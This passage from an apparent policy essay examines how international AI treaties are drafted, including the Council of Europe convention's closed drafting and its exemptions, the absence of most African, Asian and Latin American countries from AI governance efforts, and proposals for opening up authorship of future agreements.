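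The early work was fairly open. A consultation in 2021 drew 260 responses and showed broad support for a binding treaty. Once negotiations began, 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the full sessions. But governments excluded them from the drafting group and classified its documents, so campaign groups could not show drafts to their members. Governments said closed drafting would save time and let them speak frankly, since their positions had been leaking. The negotiating committee's terms of reference had called for meaningful participation by civil society. The European Commission at first wanted open drafting, but gave way after some EU governments sided with Britain and the United States.

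The two largest exemptions came from different governments. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a country opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and the companies working on their behalf, because Congress had not given the administration authority to go further. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the Americans, who won, but the EU secured a requirement that each country declare how it will deal with companies.

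On national security, the roles were reversed. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that countries such as China could not join while exempting their security services. EU governments were insisting on a national security exemption in their own AI Act, so they did not authorize the Commission to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually accepted an exemption in the treaty.

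Civil society groups opposed both exemptions. As the talks were ending, Hickok (2024) wrote in *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* that the parties' obligations should be unambiguous. The groups did win a requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights and a statement that exempt security work must respect international law. Companies said little during the talks because they could see early on that the treaty would require little of them.

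Open drafting probably would not have removed the exemptions, because campaigners would still have had no vote and Washington would still have lacked authority over companies. But it would have let parliaments and journalists see who was asking for each exemption while there was time to object, instead of relying on leaks.

The choice of countries mattered at least as much. China, India and Russia did not take part, and few countries from Africa, Asia or Latin America did. None of the 21 signatories listed by Overheid.nl is African, and only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay come from outside the Council of Europe and the EU.

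### Who is missing

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body checked which countries had joined seven major international efforts on AI, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe convention. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven efforts | Share of the group |
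|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| All UN members | 118 of 193 | 61% |

The UN has since created two bodies that are open to everyone else. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva that July. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the meeting brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society for two days. If only the 193 UN members had spoken, and had shared 16 working hours equally, each would have had about five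 minutes.

Chesterman and Hall (2026), who served on the UN advisory body, think the Dialogue's main strength is that it gives every country a seat. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, they contrast the Dialogue with an article that Sam Altman published four days before it opened, which proposed a US-led forum and did not mention the UN. Unless something changes, they expect many states to "simply import rules" that others have written.

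But neither body can write those rules. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies, and the Dialogue's chairs produce a summary. Poorer countries now have a better source of information and somewhere to object, but the drafts are still written elsewhere.

### Does taking part change minds?

In a 2019 survey experiment in four countries, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested what makes people regard international organisations as legitimate by varying how they described an organisation's procedures and results. Both affected people's confidence in the organisation. But fewer qualities mattered for security organisations than for economic ones, and limits on frontier AI would probably feel more like a security matter.

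In a laboratory experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010), participants played a game in which each did better by cheating, then voted on whether to introduce a rule that made cheating less attractive. A computer sometimes ignored the votes and decided at random. The same rule increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. This is good evidence that a vote can improve compliance, though students playing for small sums are very different from governments.

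Other research is less encouraging. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments on whether people accept decisions by public authorities. A fair procedure helped, but whether people liked the decision mattered far more.

All WHO members could take part in the pandemic negotiations, and they still have not agreed on how to share vaccines. Many smaller states objected to the Security Council veto at San Francisco in 1945, yet nearly every country has since joined the UN. Wide participation probably won't persuade a government to accept a large loss. It may do more to persuade the many countries that would lose little from an AI agreement and mainly object to taking orders.

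### "It's only a draft"

Defenders of expert drafts can argue that every treaty starts as a draft by a few people, and that governments then change the text and decide whether to ratify it. MIRI likewise expects the parties to write the real agreement themselves, with advice from experts.

A narrow group may also write a better text. The Council of Europe's negotiators deliberately kept obligations vague so that more countries would sign. One of Hoxtell's interviewees pointed out that states that dislike the strict standards in a regional treaty can try to dilute them through a weaker version at the UN, as happened with cybercrime. And if a dangerous model is spreading, a year of consultation could do more harm than a badly balanced voting rule. Buchanan and Keohane's test allows for this, since it compares an institution with the feasible alternatives and does not require perfection.

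These replies are convincing when governments have time to amend. But Scher and colleagues also want measures ready for "rapid adoption", and a finished text gives its authors more power when other people can only take it or leave it. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in 1978. Suppose one government's vote decides the matter, and its preferred strictness on a scale from 0 to 100 is *m*. If having no agreement seems as bad to it as a weak agreement at *q*, it will accept any text up to

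*m* + (*m* − *q*) = 2*m* − *q*.

Suppose the strictness a government wants, *m*, is 40. Before a crisis, it considers having no agreement as good as a text with strictness *q* = 20, so it accepts anything up to 60. A disaster then makes having no agreement look much worse, and *q* falls to 0. The government now accepts anything up to 80, twice as strict as it wants. If it could amend the text, it would move it back to 40. The crisis may also raise *m*, but the drafters' extra power comes from the government's inability to amend the text.

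The time available for changes varies widely. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 without debate, in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. The negotiators of the nuclear accident conventions had four weeks, in which they removed the worst fault in the earlier guidelines. They could do so partly because experts from several governments had already worked through the subject. Ratification is a limited check, because parliaments can usually approve or reject a treaty but not rewrite it. Other countries therefore have their best chance to change an AI draft before the crisis.

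### Widening the authorship

The cheapest remedy is to publish drafts, invite objections and answer them in public. The EU did something like this for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, around 1,000 people and organisations took part, and three drafts appeared before the final version in July 2025. Campaigners complained that the largest developers had better access than they did. Open consultations tend to favour whoever can pay staff to read every draft, so a sponsor would also need to pay for translation and for advisers to smaller governments.

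American and Chinese experts could write a text together. A joint statement from IDAIS (2023), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for mandatory registration and outside audits of advanced models, and for procedures to shut down unsafe ones immediately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more technical and includes how to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. Neither is a treaty, but a realistic next step would be a notification agreement written in English and Chinese from the start, which would expose disagreements over terms such as "superintelligence" early. However, it would not help the 118 countries in the UN's count, and the two governments might find it easy to agree on rules that mainly restrict everyone else.

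Citizens' assemblies bring in people whom neither governments nor institutes would choose. Before the 2021 climate summit, organisers of a Global Assembly picked about 100 people by lottery from around the world to hear evidence and write a declaration. A group of 100 that mirrored today's world population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans, a very different mix from the people who wrote the AI drafts. Such a group could not define an AI chip, but it could say how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress, or whether two countries should be able to veto everyone else's inspections. Governments could ignore its answer, as they largely ignored the Global Assembly's declaration in 2021.

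Middle powers could sponsor a text, giving it a route into formal negotiations. After world leaders called at the UN in September 2026 for restraint in the race to superintelligence, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. Middle powers could offer one by adopting a short draft and circulating it for comment. Chesterman and Hall think a coalition could start building an international AI agency without waiting for the United States and China. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries able to build momentum. The list includes no African or Latin American country, so relying on these sponsors could reproduce the problem on a larger scale unless they recruit more widely.

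If a crisis comes before any of this has happened, governments could adopt a narrow text provisionally and commit to renegotiating it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes a draft treaty that borrows heavily from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and is meant to avoid locking in major decisions. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the American company Comsat 61% of the votes and the job of running the system. The agreements set a timetable for replacing them. Members renegotiated between 1969 and 1971, and the permanent agreement capped any member's vote at 40%.

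Renegotiation worked there partly because the United States needed other countries as partners and customers. But renegotiation can't be taken for granted. GATT, for example, stayed provisional for 47 years. If a crisis text remains in force until everyone agrees on a replacement, the countries it favours can refuse to change it. If it lapses completely, everyone has to bargain under the threat of having no rules, which again gives an advantage to whoever has a finished text ready. A better default would let the contested parts, such as voting rights and the use of force, expire after two years while incident reporting and inspections continue.
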